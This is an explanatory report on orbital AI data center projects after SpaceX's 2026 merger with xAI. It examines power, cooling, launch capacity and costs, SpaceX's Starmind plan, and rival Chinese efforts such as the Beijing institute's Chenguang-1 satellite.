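# Orbital data center projects competing with SpaceX after its merger with xAI

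## The merger and the basics of computing in orbit

On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, announced that it had bought xAI, his artificial intelligence company, which makes the Grok chatbot. Musk wrote that the main purpose was to build orbital data centers, which are satellites that mainly compute or store data and run on their own solar panels. Three days earlier SpaceX had asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellite constellations, for permission to launch up to a million of them, according to Astronomy's *Musk sets sights on data center megaconstellation, but is it possible?* (2026).

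The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, and xAI's investors received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each share they held, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). KSL's longer version of the story, *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal*, put the combined company's shares at about $527 each, which makes an xAI share worth about $75. It was the largest merger on record, ahead of Vodafone's $203 billion takeover of Mannesmann in 2000. Musk controlled both companies, so the prices were not negotiated between independent parties. The prospectus for SpaceX's stock market listing, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), treats the purchase as one between businesses "under common control".

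Musk's stated reason was electricity. He wrote in the announcement that AI's demand for power "simply cannot be met with terrestrial solutions, even in the near term", at least not without hardship for communities and the environment. Mogensen's *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI* quotes that qualification, which several other reports dropped. Musk estimated that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years. Electricity supply for data centers is in fact tight. They used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to O'Callaghan's *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space* (2026). *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by the research group Forethought, reports that new data centers can wait years for a grid connection, and that the gas turbines that would let them avoid the wait are also backlogged.

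A shortage of power on the ground may not justify moving data centers to orbit. In an interview covered by R&D World's *Musk says the cheapest place to put AI is space*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Musk that energy makes up only 10 to 15% of what a data center costs to own and run. Most of the rest is processors, which cost no less in orbit. Musk answered that the problem is supply, because chip output keeps rising while electricity output outside China is roughly flat, so at some point there will be more chips than there is power to run them. SemiAnalysis' *To Boldly Go* finds the reverse, that data center power now exceeds what AI equipment needs and chip factories are the bottleneck. If that is right, every chip sent to orbit is one fewer on the ground, and the move adds no computing. Musk could still turn out to be right about later years, but his claim was about the near term.

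Others doubted the timing. Deutsche Bank did not expect orbital data centers to come close to matching costs on the ground until well into the 2030s, according to Isidore, in *Elon Musk's bold new plan to put AI in orbit*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said he would "be surprised if people move from land to low-Earth orbit", Condon and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale*. The deal also had a simpler motive, as xAI was in financial trouble and SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public. Martin Peers of the technology news site The Information had "no question" that the move was financial, Universe Today reported.

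Reporters that week differed on which projects rivaled Musk's plan. All of them listed Google's Project Suncatcher, a research effort to link satellites carrying the company's own AI chips. Condon and O'Brien, writing for the Associated Press, named only Suncatcher. AFP's *Launching the idea of data centers in space* (2026) added Starcloud, a startup that had put a single Nvidia AI chip into orbit in November 2025, and Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company. It included Blue Origin because of TeraWave, a planned communications network that data centers could use. A second Associated Press story, published in The Independent as *Elon Musk vows to put a million satellites in orbit* (2026), included Aetherflux, a space solar power company that plans to fly chips. CNN's Isidore included OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly considered buying the rocket maker Stoke Space.

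A few days before the announcement, the Reuters explainer *Why does Elon Musk want to put AI data centers in space?* mentioned China, whose main state space contractor had just promised gigawatt-class computing infrastructure in orbit as part of a five-year plan. None of these stories mentioned Lonestar, which stores data off Earth, or K2 Space, which builds large satellites. A HackerNoon article, *AI's Power Problem Is So Bad*, had grouped them together by mid-February, but it is a much weaker source than the news agencies.

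### Sunlight and the choice of orbit

Nearly all these projects would fly in low Earth orbit (LEO), below about 2,000 km. A rocket can carry more mass there than to higher orbits, and a signal from directly overhead reaches the ground in a few milliseconds. However, a satellite 600 km up can spend 35 minutes of each roughly 97-minute orbit in Earth's shadow, so it needs batteries to keep its chips running and extra solar panels to recharge the batteries.

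A dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit, a near-polar orbit that follows the line between day and night, avoids most of this. The pull of Earth's equatorial bulge slowly rotates the plane of a tilted orbit. At 600 km, a tilt of about 98 degrees makes the plane rotate by just under one degree a day, which matches the rate at which Earth moves around the Sun. The orbit therefore stays roughly face-on to the Sun all year. For about three months around one of the solstices, a satellite at that height still passes through Earth's shadow for up to about 20 minutes per orbit. It avoids the shadow completely only from about 1,400 km up.

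How much extra energy this yields depends on where the ground panel used for comparison is. Forethought put the advantage at three to five times a good site on Earth, while Google has said up to eight. Both figures are plausible. Sunlight above the atmosphere carries 1,361 watts per square meter, against roughly 1,000 at noon under a clear sky, and a panel on the ground also produces less when the sun is low or behind clouds, and nothing at night. If a panel in a sunny place averages 30% of its clear-sky noon output over the year, the ratio is about 4.5. At a cloudier site, where the average is 17%, the ratio is eight.

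A satellite that supplies 100 kW to its computers would have about as much power as the International Space Station, enough for perhaps 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips and the rest of their servers. A data center on the ground can draw hundreds of megawatts, according to O'Callaghan, which is thousands of times as much. Solar panels that convert 30% of sunlight produce 1,361 × 0.30, or about 408 watts per square meter. In constant sunlight, the satellite would therefore need 100,000 ÷ 408, or about 245 square meters of panels, slightly less than the area of a doubles tennis court. In an orbit with 35 minutes of darkness per lap, it would need about 385 square meters, before any battery losses. Panels also degrade with age, so a designer would add a margin in either case.

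### Heat and mass

Practically all the power that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Space is cold, but it is also a vacuum, and a vacuum insulates. The Independent compared it to the gap in the wall of a Thermos. Some of the coverage got this backwards, including Isidore, who wrote that the environment of space "keeps the tech cool". With no surrounding air or water to carry heat away, a satellite has to shed it as infrared light from a radiator, in practice a large flat panel with coolant or heat pipes running through it.

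The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the size. A panel that radiates from both faces emits

P = 2 × ε × σ × A × T⁴

where P is the power in watts, A is the area of the panel in square meters, T is its temperature in kelvins, σ is a constant of nature (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) and ε is the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 for how well the surface radiates. At 300 K, about 27 °C, and an emissivity of 0.9, each square meter of panel sheds about 830 watts. Getting rid of 100 kW takes about 120 square meters, half the area of the solar panels.

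The 120-square-meter figure is for a radiator in empty space, but a real one also absorbs heat from the Sun and Earth. Turning the panel edge-on to the Sun avoids most of the sunlight, but at 600 km an upright panel still absorbs roughly 100 watts per square meter of infrared radiation from Earth. This raises the area needed to about 140 square meters. A hotter radiator can be much smaller, because the heat it emits rises with the fourth power of its temperature. At 330 K, the original 120 square meters shrinks to about 83. The chips limit how hot the radiator can run, because they have to be hotter than the coolant and fail sooner at higher temperatures.

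So heat is no barrier in principle. But Josep Jornet, an engineer at Northeastern University, told reporters that Musk's data centers would need "massive, fragile structures that have never been built before", and nobody has flown radiators on the necessary scale. Forethought was less concerned. It estimated that light carbon fiber panels could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram of radiator, compared with about 13 for the space station's. At those rates, the 100 kW satellite would need roughly 280 to 590 kg of radiator instead of 7.7 tonnes. The lower weights depend on prototype materials, and they matter a great deal because a rocket has to lift the radiators into orbit.

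The usual measure is specific power, the electrical power a satellite supplies per kilogram. The mass to launch is the power needed divided by the specific power. At 50 watts per kilogram, a 100 kW satellite weighs 2 tonnes and a gigawatt of such satellites weighs 20,000 tonnes. At 100 watts per kilogram, both figures halve. The launch cost per watt is the price per kilogram to orbit divided by the specific power, so doubling the specific power saves as much on launch as halving the price per kilogram.

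A heavy part hurts more than one might expect, since the parts combine as reciprocals:

1/total = 1/panels + 1/radiators + 1/everything else

Suppose a satellite's solar panels provide 150 watts per kilogram, its radiators 250, and its chips, structure and engines together 100. (Only the radiator figure comes from a published estimate; the others are for illustration.) The whole satellite then provides about 48 watts per kilogram. With radiators like the space station's, at 13 watts per kilogram, the total falls to about 11, and improving the other parts could not raise it above 13.

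### Radiation, repairs and data links

Above the atmosphere, energetic particles from the Sun and deep space strike the chips. A strike can flip a stored bit, which software can often detect and correct, or it can destroy a circuit. Exposure is greater in orbits over the poles, where Earth's magnetic field gives less protection. On the ground, a technician would replace a failed processor. In orbit it can't be replaced, so its share of the solar panel and radiator capacity goes unused.

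Forethought assumed that failures of all kinds would remove 9% of the computing capacity each year. After five years, about the life of one of SpaceX's present internet satellites, 62% of the original capacity would remain. An operator would have to launch replacements or include spare chips from the start, as Aetherflux's chief executive, Baiju Bhatt, suggested. Each spare chip would cost tens of thousands of dollars. The 9% is a guess, and Forethought said the true rate could be higher or lower. A handful of chips in orbit for a few months is too small a test to establish the rate.

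The satellites also have to send their results to the ground. A satellite in LEO stays in view of any one ground station for only about ten minutes per pass, so the plans rely on optical links, which use lasers to carry data between satellites and down to Earth. Clouds block lasers, so an operator needs ground stations in several places or a radio link as a fallback.

The links between satellites also limit what kind of AI work can move to orbit. To train a large model, thousands of chips work on one calculation and exchange results at every step, over cables far faster than today's laser links. Inference, which is running a finished model to answer a question, can be done on one or a few chips, and the question and answer may be a few kilobytes of text. Forethought therefore expected orbital data centers to do inference, at least early on.

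### Three uses that the coverage mixed

Projects that put processors in space seek quite different customers, and only some of them depend on Musk's argument about electricity. Much of the reporting treated them all as one industry.

The easiest use to justify is processing data that satellites themselves collect. Some imaging satellites produce nearly 50 terabytes a day, the cooling researcher Ablimit Aili told O'Callaghan. Sending all of that down would take about 4.6 gigabits per second around the clock, but each ground station is in range of the satellite for only minutes at a time. A chip on board, or on a nearby satellite, could pick out the useful pictures of a wildfire and discard the rest. This can pay off with a few chips and at today's launch prices, because the alternative is an expensive downlink rather than a cheap data center on the ground.

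Lonestar argues that a copy of valuable records stored off Earth is safe from whatever happens there, and possibly from hackers too. Its customers pay for that distance as a kind of insurance. Storage needs far less power than AI, so hardly any of the calculations about solar panels and radiators apply.

In February, Musk promised to run large AI models in orbit for people on the ground. Orbit has the least natural advantage for this use, because the questions come from Earth and the answers have to return there. Space offers only sunlight and freedom from land, permits and grid queues, and those benefits have to outweigh launch costs, failed chips and slower links. Starcloud ran a small AI model on a single Nvidia chip in orbit, which tested whether ordinary hardware works there but did not lower the cost of a gigawatt. This is also the only one of the three uses that needs gigawatts, which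 would require tens of thousands of tonnes in orbit.

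## SpaceX's plan and its lead in launch

SpaceX wants to add 100 gigawatts of computing in orbit every year. In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, van Berkel (2026) quotes Musk's calculation that a million tonnes of satellites a year, with each tonne supplying 100 kW of computing power, would add that much. SpaceX used the same figures in the prospectus for its stock market listing, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and wrote that the plan would take "thousands of launches per year".

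The number of flights depends on Starship, the large rocket that SpaceX is still testing. SpaceX designed the current version, V3, to lift 100 tonnes to low Earth orbit and to return both of its stages for reuse. At that capacity, launching a million tonnes a year would take 10,000 flights, or one every 53 minutes. Later versions are supposed to carry 200 tonnes, which would cut the number to 5,000, or one every hour and 45 minutes. Musk's target is 10,000 Starship launches a year by 2030, according to *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (Wall, 2026). This matches the computing target if each flight carries 100 tonnes. A single gigawatt would take 100 such flights. Van Berkel's paper gives 50 for V3, but that figure is right only for the 200-tonne versions.

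Musk's arithmetic also assumes 100 kW of power per tonne of satellite, including the chips and radiators. Van Berkel estimated from the size of the solar panels that SpaceX's newest internet satellite, the Starlink V3, generates about 100 kW and weighs 2 tonnes. That is half the power per tonne that Musk assumes, and the V3 carries no AI servers. If the data center satellites did no better, adding 100 GW a year would take two million tonnes of satellites and 20,000 flights annually.

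### How far ahead SpaceX is

SpaceX reported these totals for its own launches:

| Period | Launches | Tonnes to orbit | Tonnes per launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 98 | 1,210 | 12.3 |
| 2024 | 138 | 1,699 | 12.3 |
| 2025 | 170 | 2,213 | 13.0 |
| January to March 2026 | 40 | 556 | 13.9 |

The company also says it has launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit in each year since 2023. If so, everyone else combined, including China, launched less than about 550 tonnes in 2025, an amount SpaceX matched in the first three months of 2026.

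Most of SpaceX's launches carry its own payloads. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that only 10 of SpaceX's 38 launches in the second quarter of 2026 were for outside customers. Its lead in tonnage is therefore partly due to having a huge constellation to fill, which most other launch companies don't have. The lead still matters a great deal, because an orbital data center company needs the same ability to build rockets and satellites in series and fly them every few days.

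SpaceX built its lead in launch by reusing the first stage, or booster, of its Falcon 9 rocket. More than 540 of its roughly 650 orbital launches up to March 2026 used a booster that had flown before, and one booster had been reused 34 times. But SpaceX still discards the upper stage on every Falcon 9 flight, and its number of launches has stopped growing. It launched 78 times in the first half of 2026, slightly below its 2025 pace.

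Falcon 9 could not carry out the data center plan. If everything SpaceX launched in 2025 had been data center satellites, they would have supplied only 221 megawatts at Musk's figure of 100 kW per tonne. The plan's million tonnes a year is about 450 times what SpaceX launched in 2025, and 135 times the total it had launched in its history by March 2026. SpaceX's tonnage grew by 30% in 2025, and at that rate it would reach a million tonnes a year in the late 2040s.

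### What customers pay and what SpaceX spends

The price of a launch is what the customer pays, and the cost is what SpaceX spends. Writers on orbital data centers often confuse the two, as SpaceX does in its prospectus. Citing NASA, the company credits the first Falcon 9 with cutting "launch cost" to about $2,700 per kilogram, from a historical average of $18,500. But the $2,700 is a price, calculated by dividing an old list price of $62 million by the 22.8 tonnes that a Falcon 9 can lift if SpaceX doesn't recover the booster.

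The venture investor Tunguz put a Falcon 9 launch at $67 million, which was the list price in 2022 and has since gone up. A Falcon 9 that saves enough fuel to land its booster lifts about 17 tonnes, so a customer who filled the rocket at that price would pay roughly $3,900 per kilogram. Small customers pay more per kilogram on rideshare flights, where many small satellites share one rocket. In 2025, SpaceX charged $325,000 for the first 50 kg and $6,500 for each additional kilogram, so a one-tonne data center satellite would have cost about $6.5 million to launch this way.

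SpaceX's own cost is much less certain. The best-known figures date from 2020, when Musk said that relaunching a used Falcon 9 cost about $15 million, and another SpaceX executive put the full cost at $28 million. For a 17-tonne payload, that is about $900 and $1,650 per kilogram, respectively. If the 2020 figures are still roughly right, SpaceX launches its own satellites for between a quarter and a half of what it charges a rival for a full rocket.

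SpaceX's published aim for Starship is to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99%. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) repeated the figure without its baseline, which the prospectus gives as the historical average of $18,500 per kilogram. A 99% cut would bring the cost to about $185 per kilogram, about 93% below the $2,700 for Falcon 9. Van Berkel used a similar figure, $200. But $185 would be SpaceX's own cost, and it could charge other companies far more.

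### What Starship has done by December 2026

Starship first flew in 2023 but did not reach orbit until September 2026. On its 13th test flight, on 24 July, it released next-generation Starlink satellites for the first time, according to Boyle (2026), in *Lucky 13! Starship Deploys Starlink Satellites and Splashes Down Intact*. It carried 20 of them, Moon (2026) reported in *SpaceX's 13th Starship flight test launches with Starlink's next-gen satellites*, but the flight was suborbital. Flight 14, on 28 September, was the first to reach orbit and leave satellites there, Wall (2026) reported in *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time*. There were 26 of them, according to TechSpot's *SpaceX's Starship finally reaches orbit and puts 26 Starlink satellites into space* (2026).

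Flight 15 lifted off on 13 November with another 26 satellites, all of which reached orbit, according to SpaceX. After 22.5 hours the upper stage returned to Texas, where the launch tower caught it between two mechanical arms. It was the first Starship SpaceX had recovered from orbit, according to CBS News' *SpaceX pulls off dramatic midair catch of Starship rocket after fiery plunge* (2026). SpaceX had meant to catch the booster too, but a low-fuel alarm sent it to a splashdown in the Gulf of Mexico, where it exploded, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage After Booster Explodes in Gulf* (2026).

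The two orbital flights each carried 26 V3 satellites, or about 52 tonnes at van Berkel's figure of 2 tonnes per satellite. That is half of what SpaceX designed the rocket to lift. Even so, SpaceX estimated that 26 V3 satellites provide roughly as much network capacity as ten Falcon 9 launches carrying the older model, according to David (2026), in *Starship Flight 15*.

SpaceX has not yet shown that it can reuse a Starship quickly. It has reused two boosters, both of an earlier version, and has never reused an upper stage. The upper stage is harder to reuse because it returns from orbit, much faster than the booster, and its heat shield has to survive in good enough shape to fly again. If the shield needs weeks of repairs after each flight, SpaceX would need hundreds of upper stages to launch once an hour.

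SpaceX would also need more launch sites. In May 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, raised the limit at SpaceX's Texas site from 5 Starship flights a year to 25, according to the investment research firm Sacra. Twenty-five full loads would total 2,500 tonnes, more than SpaceX launched in all of 2025 and enough for 250 megawatts of data center satellites. To fly 10,000 times a year, SpaceX would need 400 sites with the same limit, or a few with far higher limits. In the prospectus, SpaceX lists new land, launch pads, propellant plants and power supplies among the things it still has to secure.

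Starship can already add substantially to SpaceX's lead, and may do so in 2027. But it is nowhere near able to do what the 100 GW plan requires, and one successful catch is little evidence of how soon it could.

### The Starmind satellite

SpaceX calls its planned constellation Starmind. In November 2026, the FCC authorized up to a million of the satellites at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 km (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). SpaceX has not launched any of them yet.

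Each satellite would be about 100 feet (30 m) high and 250 feet (76 m) across, with a liquid-cooled radiator of 1,800 square feet (167 m²), according to Kiplinger's *The Companies Placing Bets on Putting Data Centers in Space*. Szondy gives a span of 70 to 75 m, which is wider than a Boeing 747. The first satellites would carry Nvidia chips. SpaceX hopes to switch later to its own chips from Terafab, a factory project with Tesla and Intel.

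The size of the radiator shows roughly how much computing each satellite could do. After allowing for heat from Earth, 167 square meters (1,800 square feet) of radiator could shed about 120 kW at 27 °C, or about 185 kW at 57 °C. If the 1,800 square feet counts both faces of the panel, these figures halve. A satellite with 120 kW could power one rack of current AI servers. It would weigh 1.2 tonnes at Musk's figure of 100 kW per tonne, or 2.4 tonnes at the 50 kW per tonne estimated for the Starlink V3.

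Musk dismisses doubts about cooling. He told an audience this year that "SpaceX knows how to do heat rejection in space", citing 10,000 satellites as proof. His argument has some merit. If van Berkel's estimate for the Starlink V3 is right, SpaceX already flies satellites that generate nearly as much power as a Starmind satellite would need. However, the first V3s have been in orbit only since late September, and an internet satellite's heat isn't concentrated in a rack of processors running at full power all day.

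Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, told Scientific American that elaborate cooling systems add more ways to fail, and that even tiny failure rates become large problems at this scale. One percent of a million satellites is 10,000, nearly as many as the entire Starlink network has today. Another expert told the magazine, "I know who is in the lead," but could not say whether SpaceX's experience would carry over to data centers.

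### What SpaceX told investors

Musk called orbital AI a "no-brainer" at Davos in January 2026, but SpaceX warned investors that its orbital data centers involve unproven technologies and may never be commercially viable, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX's IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*. Companies selling shares list even unlikely risks because investors can sue over omissions, so the warning is weak evidence that SpaceX expects to fail.

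SpaceX acknowledged in the prospectus that "AI compute satellites at scale need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling." It could launch a few early satellites without full reuse, but more slowly and at higher cost. The condition of the upper stage after landing is therefore about the most important thing to watch in SpaceX's program.

SpaceX is also short of chips. It told investors that computing in orbit at scale would take "significantly more than are currently available to us", Tom's Hardware reported. Terafab is meant to fix the shortage, but so far SpaceX and Tesla have agreed only on a general framework, with no budget or schedule. Reaching 100 GW a year would require an enormous number of chips. Van Berkel found that forecasts of the data center capacity the whole world will add in 2030 for AI training and for inference were each well below 100 GW.

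SpaceX and Musk have also given different dates. SpaceX said in June that it expected to begin deploying the satellites "as early as 2028". In August, Musk said the company planned to launch orbital data centers in 2027, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026). Both could be true if SpaceX launches a few test satellites in 2027 and starts the main deployment later, but the prospectus is the safer guide because Musk's dates often slip.

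Meanwhile, nearly all the money is going into data centers on the ground. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX spent $7.7 billion on its AI business and $1.1 billion on rockets and other space work. SpaceWar noted that the orbital program did not appear among the company's assets. By the end of June, SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity on Earth, and Musk said in August that it would have up to 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027. SpaceX therefore does not seem to expect a shortage of electricity on the ground to stop this expansion in the near term, although Musk gave that shortage as his reason for going to orbit.

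About 302 million of Musk's shares vest only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and completes data centers away from Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. That is a thousand times the 100 GW target. At 100 kW per tonne, it would take a billion tonnes of satellites, too much to launch from Earth with any rocket now planned. SpaceX proposes to build on the Moon and send payloads into space from there with an electromagnetic launcher.

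### Amazon's objection

In March 2026 Amazon, which is building an internet constellation to compete with Starlink, told the FCC that SpaceX would need "centuries" to deploy a million satellites. The FCC's chair, Brendan Carr, replied that Amazon should worry about its own constellation, which was behind schedule. That delay has no bearing on whether Amazon's estimate for SpaceX was right.

At its 2025 launch rate, SpaceX could never have built a constellation of a million satellites. A Falcon 9 carries 20 to 29 Starlink satellites. If all 170 of SpaceX's launches that year had carried 29, it would have put up 4,930 satellites, and launching a million would have taken 203 years. But the satellites last about five years, so at that rate the constellation would stop growing at about 25,000, when every new satellite would be replacing an old one.

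SpaceX answers this kind of objection in its prospectus by arguing that a fully reusable Starship could launch a million tonnes a year, enough to fill Starmind in one to three years. That depends on the 10,000 flights a year that Musk wants by 2030. Just keeping a million satellites in orbit would take fewer flights. SpaceX would have to launch 200,000 satellites a year, which at 1.2 to 2.4 tonnes each means 2,400 to 4,800 Starship flights carrying 100 tonnes, or 7 to 13 a day. Starship has flown four times in 2026, as of early December.

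Amazon's objection is a good reason to doubt that SpaceX will launch a million satellites, but it matters less to the competition. If Starship reached 200 flights a year, somewhat more than SpaceX's total launches in 2025, and all of them carried Starmind satellites, it would launch 20,000 tonnes a year. After five years, SpaceX would have 100,000 tonnes of data center satellites in orbit, supplying 5 to 10 gigawatts at 50 to 100 kW per tonne. SpaceX could miss its target by more than 90% and still have a constellation that no rival could match without a comparable rocket.

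### Competitor and carrier

Blue Origin and the Chinese projects have access to rockets of their own. Most of the other projects have to buy launches, and for an American company the obvious seller is SpaceX. According to Kiplinger, Google has acknowledged that its plans depend on SpaceX making launch much cheaper and passing the savings on to its customers.

So far, SpaceX has been willing to launch competitors' satellites. In 2025 it launched internet satellites for Amazon on Falcon 9, although they will compete with Starlink. SpaceX makes money on such flights, and refusing them would push customers toward other rockets and help those rockets get established. Refusing might also attract the attention of antitrust regulators, a risk the prospectus mentions in connection with SpaceX's strong position in launch.

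High prices and long waits are a bigger threat to rivals than SpaceX refusing to launch their satellites. If Starship's cost fell to $185 per kilogram and SpaceX charged outsiders $1,500, a rival would pay about eight times as much as SpaceX to launch the same satellite. The rival would probably still buy, since $1,500 is well below the Falcon 9 price. SpaceX has no reason to charge less until a competitor offers a cheaper rocket. Its launch costs could therefore fall by 90% without making orbital computing affordable for other companies.

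Waiting times could matter sooner. Starship flights will be scarce for the next few years, and SpaceX already wants them for Starmind, 100,000 V3 Starlinks, its mobile phone satellites and NASA's Moon landings. According to the retailer Basenor's *SpaceX S-1 Filing*, the prospectus allows SpaceX to put its own orbital computing payloads ahead of customers' missions. A retailer's blog is a weak source on securities law, but SpaceX would have an incentive to do this whatever the contracts allow. Its space business, which includes launches for customers, brought in $962 million in the second quarter, compared with $2.56 billion from AI. If SpaceX had to choose between launching a rival's data centers and launching its own, it might well decide that the launch fee wasn't worth the delay.

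## China's plans: the state contractor, the Beijing institute and the Three-Body satellites

Chinese projects do not have to buy launches from SpaceX, because China has its own rockets. There are three separate projects, which news reports often merged into one five-year plan to build gigawatt data centers 800 km above Earth. The five-year promise came from the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), the state company that builds the Long March rockets. The altitude came from a research institute backed by the city of Beijing, and the institute does not expect to finish until 2035. The 12 computing satellites already in orbit came from the third project, run by Zhejiang Lab, a nonprofit research laboratory in Hangzhou, and ADA Space, a commercial satellite company.

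Developing Telecoms' *China plans to launch space data centres over next five years* is a typical example of the confusion. It presented the 12 satellites as a step toward CASC's goal and credited Zhejiang Lab with ADA Space's plan for 2,800 satellites.

| Organization | Plan | Stated size | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASC | Computing infrastructure in orbit | "Gigawatt-class" | 2030 |
| Beijing Astro-future Institute of Space Technology | 16 data centers at 700 to 800 km | About 16 GW | 2035 |
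| Zhejiang Lab | Three-Body constellation, 1,000 satellites | 1,000 POPS | About 2032 |
| ADA Space | Star Compute, 2,800 satellites | 2,400 for inference, 400 for training | Before 2035 |

A POPS is a million billion (10¹⁵) operations per second. It measures computing speed, not electrical power, so Zhejiang Lab's target can't be compared directly with the gigawatt figures above, though it is far smaller.

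### CASC's gigawatt promise

On 29 January 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV reported that CASC had vowed to "construct gigawatt-class space digital-intelligence infrastructure" over the next five years. The system would combine computing, storage and data links, and process data from Earth in orbit. Chen reports in *China plans space‑based AI data centres, challenging Musk's SpaceX ambitions* that a CASC policy document from December 2025 had described solar-powered hubs that would take over energy-intensive AI work and form an industrial-scale "Space Cloud" by 2030.

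Chen's report for Reuters mentions no budget, orbit or number of satellites. SpaceNews' *China eyes space resources, space tourism and on-orbit digital infrastructure* describes the announcement as a sign of "broad strategic intent rather than confirmed funding and schedules". That seems right, since CASC also promised space tourism, better debris tracking and feasibility studies for asteroid mining.

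Launching even one gigawatt by 2030 would be a huge undertaking. At 100 watts per kilogram, it would weigh 10,000 tonnes, so CASC would have to launch an average of 2,000 tonnes a year from 2026 to 2030 for this project alone. SpaceX launched 2,213 tonnes in total in 2025.

CASC's plan is also separate from the national one, the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets the Chinese government's priorities for 2026 to 2030 and was approved in March 2026. In its December document, CASC had called the combination of solar power in space and AI computing a core pillar of the coming national plan. But in August, its Communist Party committee described the approved plan rather differently in *以实干担当书写航天强国建设时代答卷* (中国航天科技集团, 2026).

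According to the committee, this is the first five-year plan to make becoming a "space power" a national goal. The plan's major projects include deep-space exploration and satellite internet. It also names aerospace as one of six emerging pillar industries, whose combined output should pass 10 trillion yuan (about $1.5 trillion) by 2030. The committee listed communications, navigation, remote sensing and data relay among the satellites CASC would develop, but not orbital data centers. It put AI on a list of future industries to prepare for, along with quantum technology and hydrogen.

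The party committee's article doesn't mention an order from Beijing for CASC to put a gigawatt of computing in orbit. The article is not the plan itself, but the committee would probably have mentioned such an order if Beijing had given one.

### Sixteen data centers at 700 to 800 km

In November 2025, the Beijing Astro-future Institute of Space Technology announced a more specific plan. Its network would have 16 data centers in a dawn-dusk orbit, with an estimated total of 16 gigawatts of solar power (Yang and Wang, 2025, *Beijing institute plans to build space data centers*).

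This works out to one gigawatt per data center. At 100 watts per kilogram, each would weigh 10,000 tonnes, about 24 times as much as the International Space Station, and would need about 2.5 square kilometers of solar panels. No rocket could launch one in one piece, so the institute plans to launch modules and dock them in orbit.

SpaceX's design would instead use up to a million separate satellites, each supplying about 100 kW. The institute's approach would let engineers connect thousands of chips by cable inside one structure. This would avoid the slow laser links that make it hard to train large AI models across many satellites, which matters because training such models is one of the institute's long-term aims. But nobody has assembled anything close to this size in space, and a structure covering square kilometers could easily be hit by debris, which is common at around 800 km.

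The institute planned three stages. From 2025 to 2027 it would test power and cooling technology and launch several trial satellites. From 2028 to 2030 it would try to bring the cost of computing in orbit down to the cost on the ground. From 2031 it would mass-produce modules, and it would finish the large data centers by 2035. Tang (2025), in *Beijing Institute to Build China's First Space Computing Center*, gave the same stages but also wrote that the institute would build its center "within the next five years". This may be why the altitude was linked to CASC's deadline.

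Tang also reported targets for computing speed. The network was to reach 1,000 petaflops within three years and 400,000 by 2030, which was supposedly as much as all of China's data centers on the ground had at the time. (A petaflops is 10¹⁵ calculations per second on numbers with decimal points.)

Beijing's science and technology commission and the city agency that runs the Zhongguancun Science Park announced the project and promised it more support. The city has since made orbital data centers a priority in its plans for 2026 to 2030, according to *北京太空数据中心建设取得重大阶段性进展，稳步推进“算力上天”* (张, 2026). The clearest evidence of official backing therefore comes from the city rather than the national government.

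Most of the potential money would come from banks. China in Space's *China Seriously Backs Space-Based Compute With Over 57 Billion Yuan Financed* reported that Orbital Chenguang, a company the institute set up to develop the data centers, closed its first funding round in April 2026. The company also obtained credit lines worth 57.7 billion yuan (about $8.4 billion) from a dozen banks. Semafor's *China bets on data centers in space* (2026) described the banks as state-owned or state-linked.

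TechRepublic's *China Startup Secures $8.4B in Credit Lines for Orbital Data Center Push* cautioned that the company could not spend the $8.4 billion immediately. It would have to repay whatever it borrowed. The sum is large for a startup, but launching 160,000 tonnes at $2,700 per kilogram, the old Falcon 9 figure, would cost $432 billion, about 50 times as much. SpaceX spent nearly $8.4 billion on its AI business in the first three months of 2026.

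### The Chenguang-1 test satellite

The institute's first test satellite, Chenguang-1, launched on 24 July 2026 on a Kinetica-1 rocket (Lijian-1 in Chinese) from the Jiuquan launch center in the Gobi Desert. The institute had planned to launch it around the end of 2025. The satellite reached a dawn-dusk orbit a little over 700 km up, according to 北京日报's *京研“算力上天”技术启动验证* (2026). 付 (2026) reported in *力箭一号“一箭5星”发射成功* that Orbital Chenguang was responsible for the overall design and that the satellite company Spacety built it.

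Chenguang-1 carries one server with eight AI processors. Zhang Shancong, the institute's director, said before the launch that its computing capacity was "not large" but the institute needed to take this small step first. The satellite's power and cooling systems are more interesting than its computer because the larger design depends on them.

Its solar array concentrates sunlight onto the cells, so it needs less of the expensive cell material, although such arrays generally have to point at the Sun more accurately. The satellite distributes power at 270 volts, which Zhang said was the highest of any spacecraft in orbit. A high voltage saves weight because the same power needs less current and therefore thinner wires. Delivering 6 kW takes 22 amps at 270 volts, compared with 214 amps at 28 volts, which is common on small satellites.

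For cooling, Chenguang-1 uses a flexible radiator made with graphene, a form of carbon that conducts heat very well. Zhang said it could shed 500 watts per square meter, so 12 square meters would be enough for the satellite's full power. That figure is believable, since it is somewhat below the roughly 720 watts that an ideal two-sided panel at 27 °C could shed after allowing for heat from Earth. Zhang did not say how many watts the radiator sheds per kilogram, which is more important. At 500 watts per square meter, a gigawatt data center would need two square kilometers of radiators.

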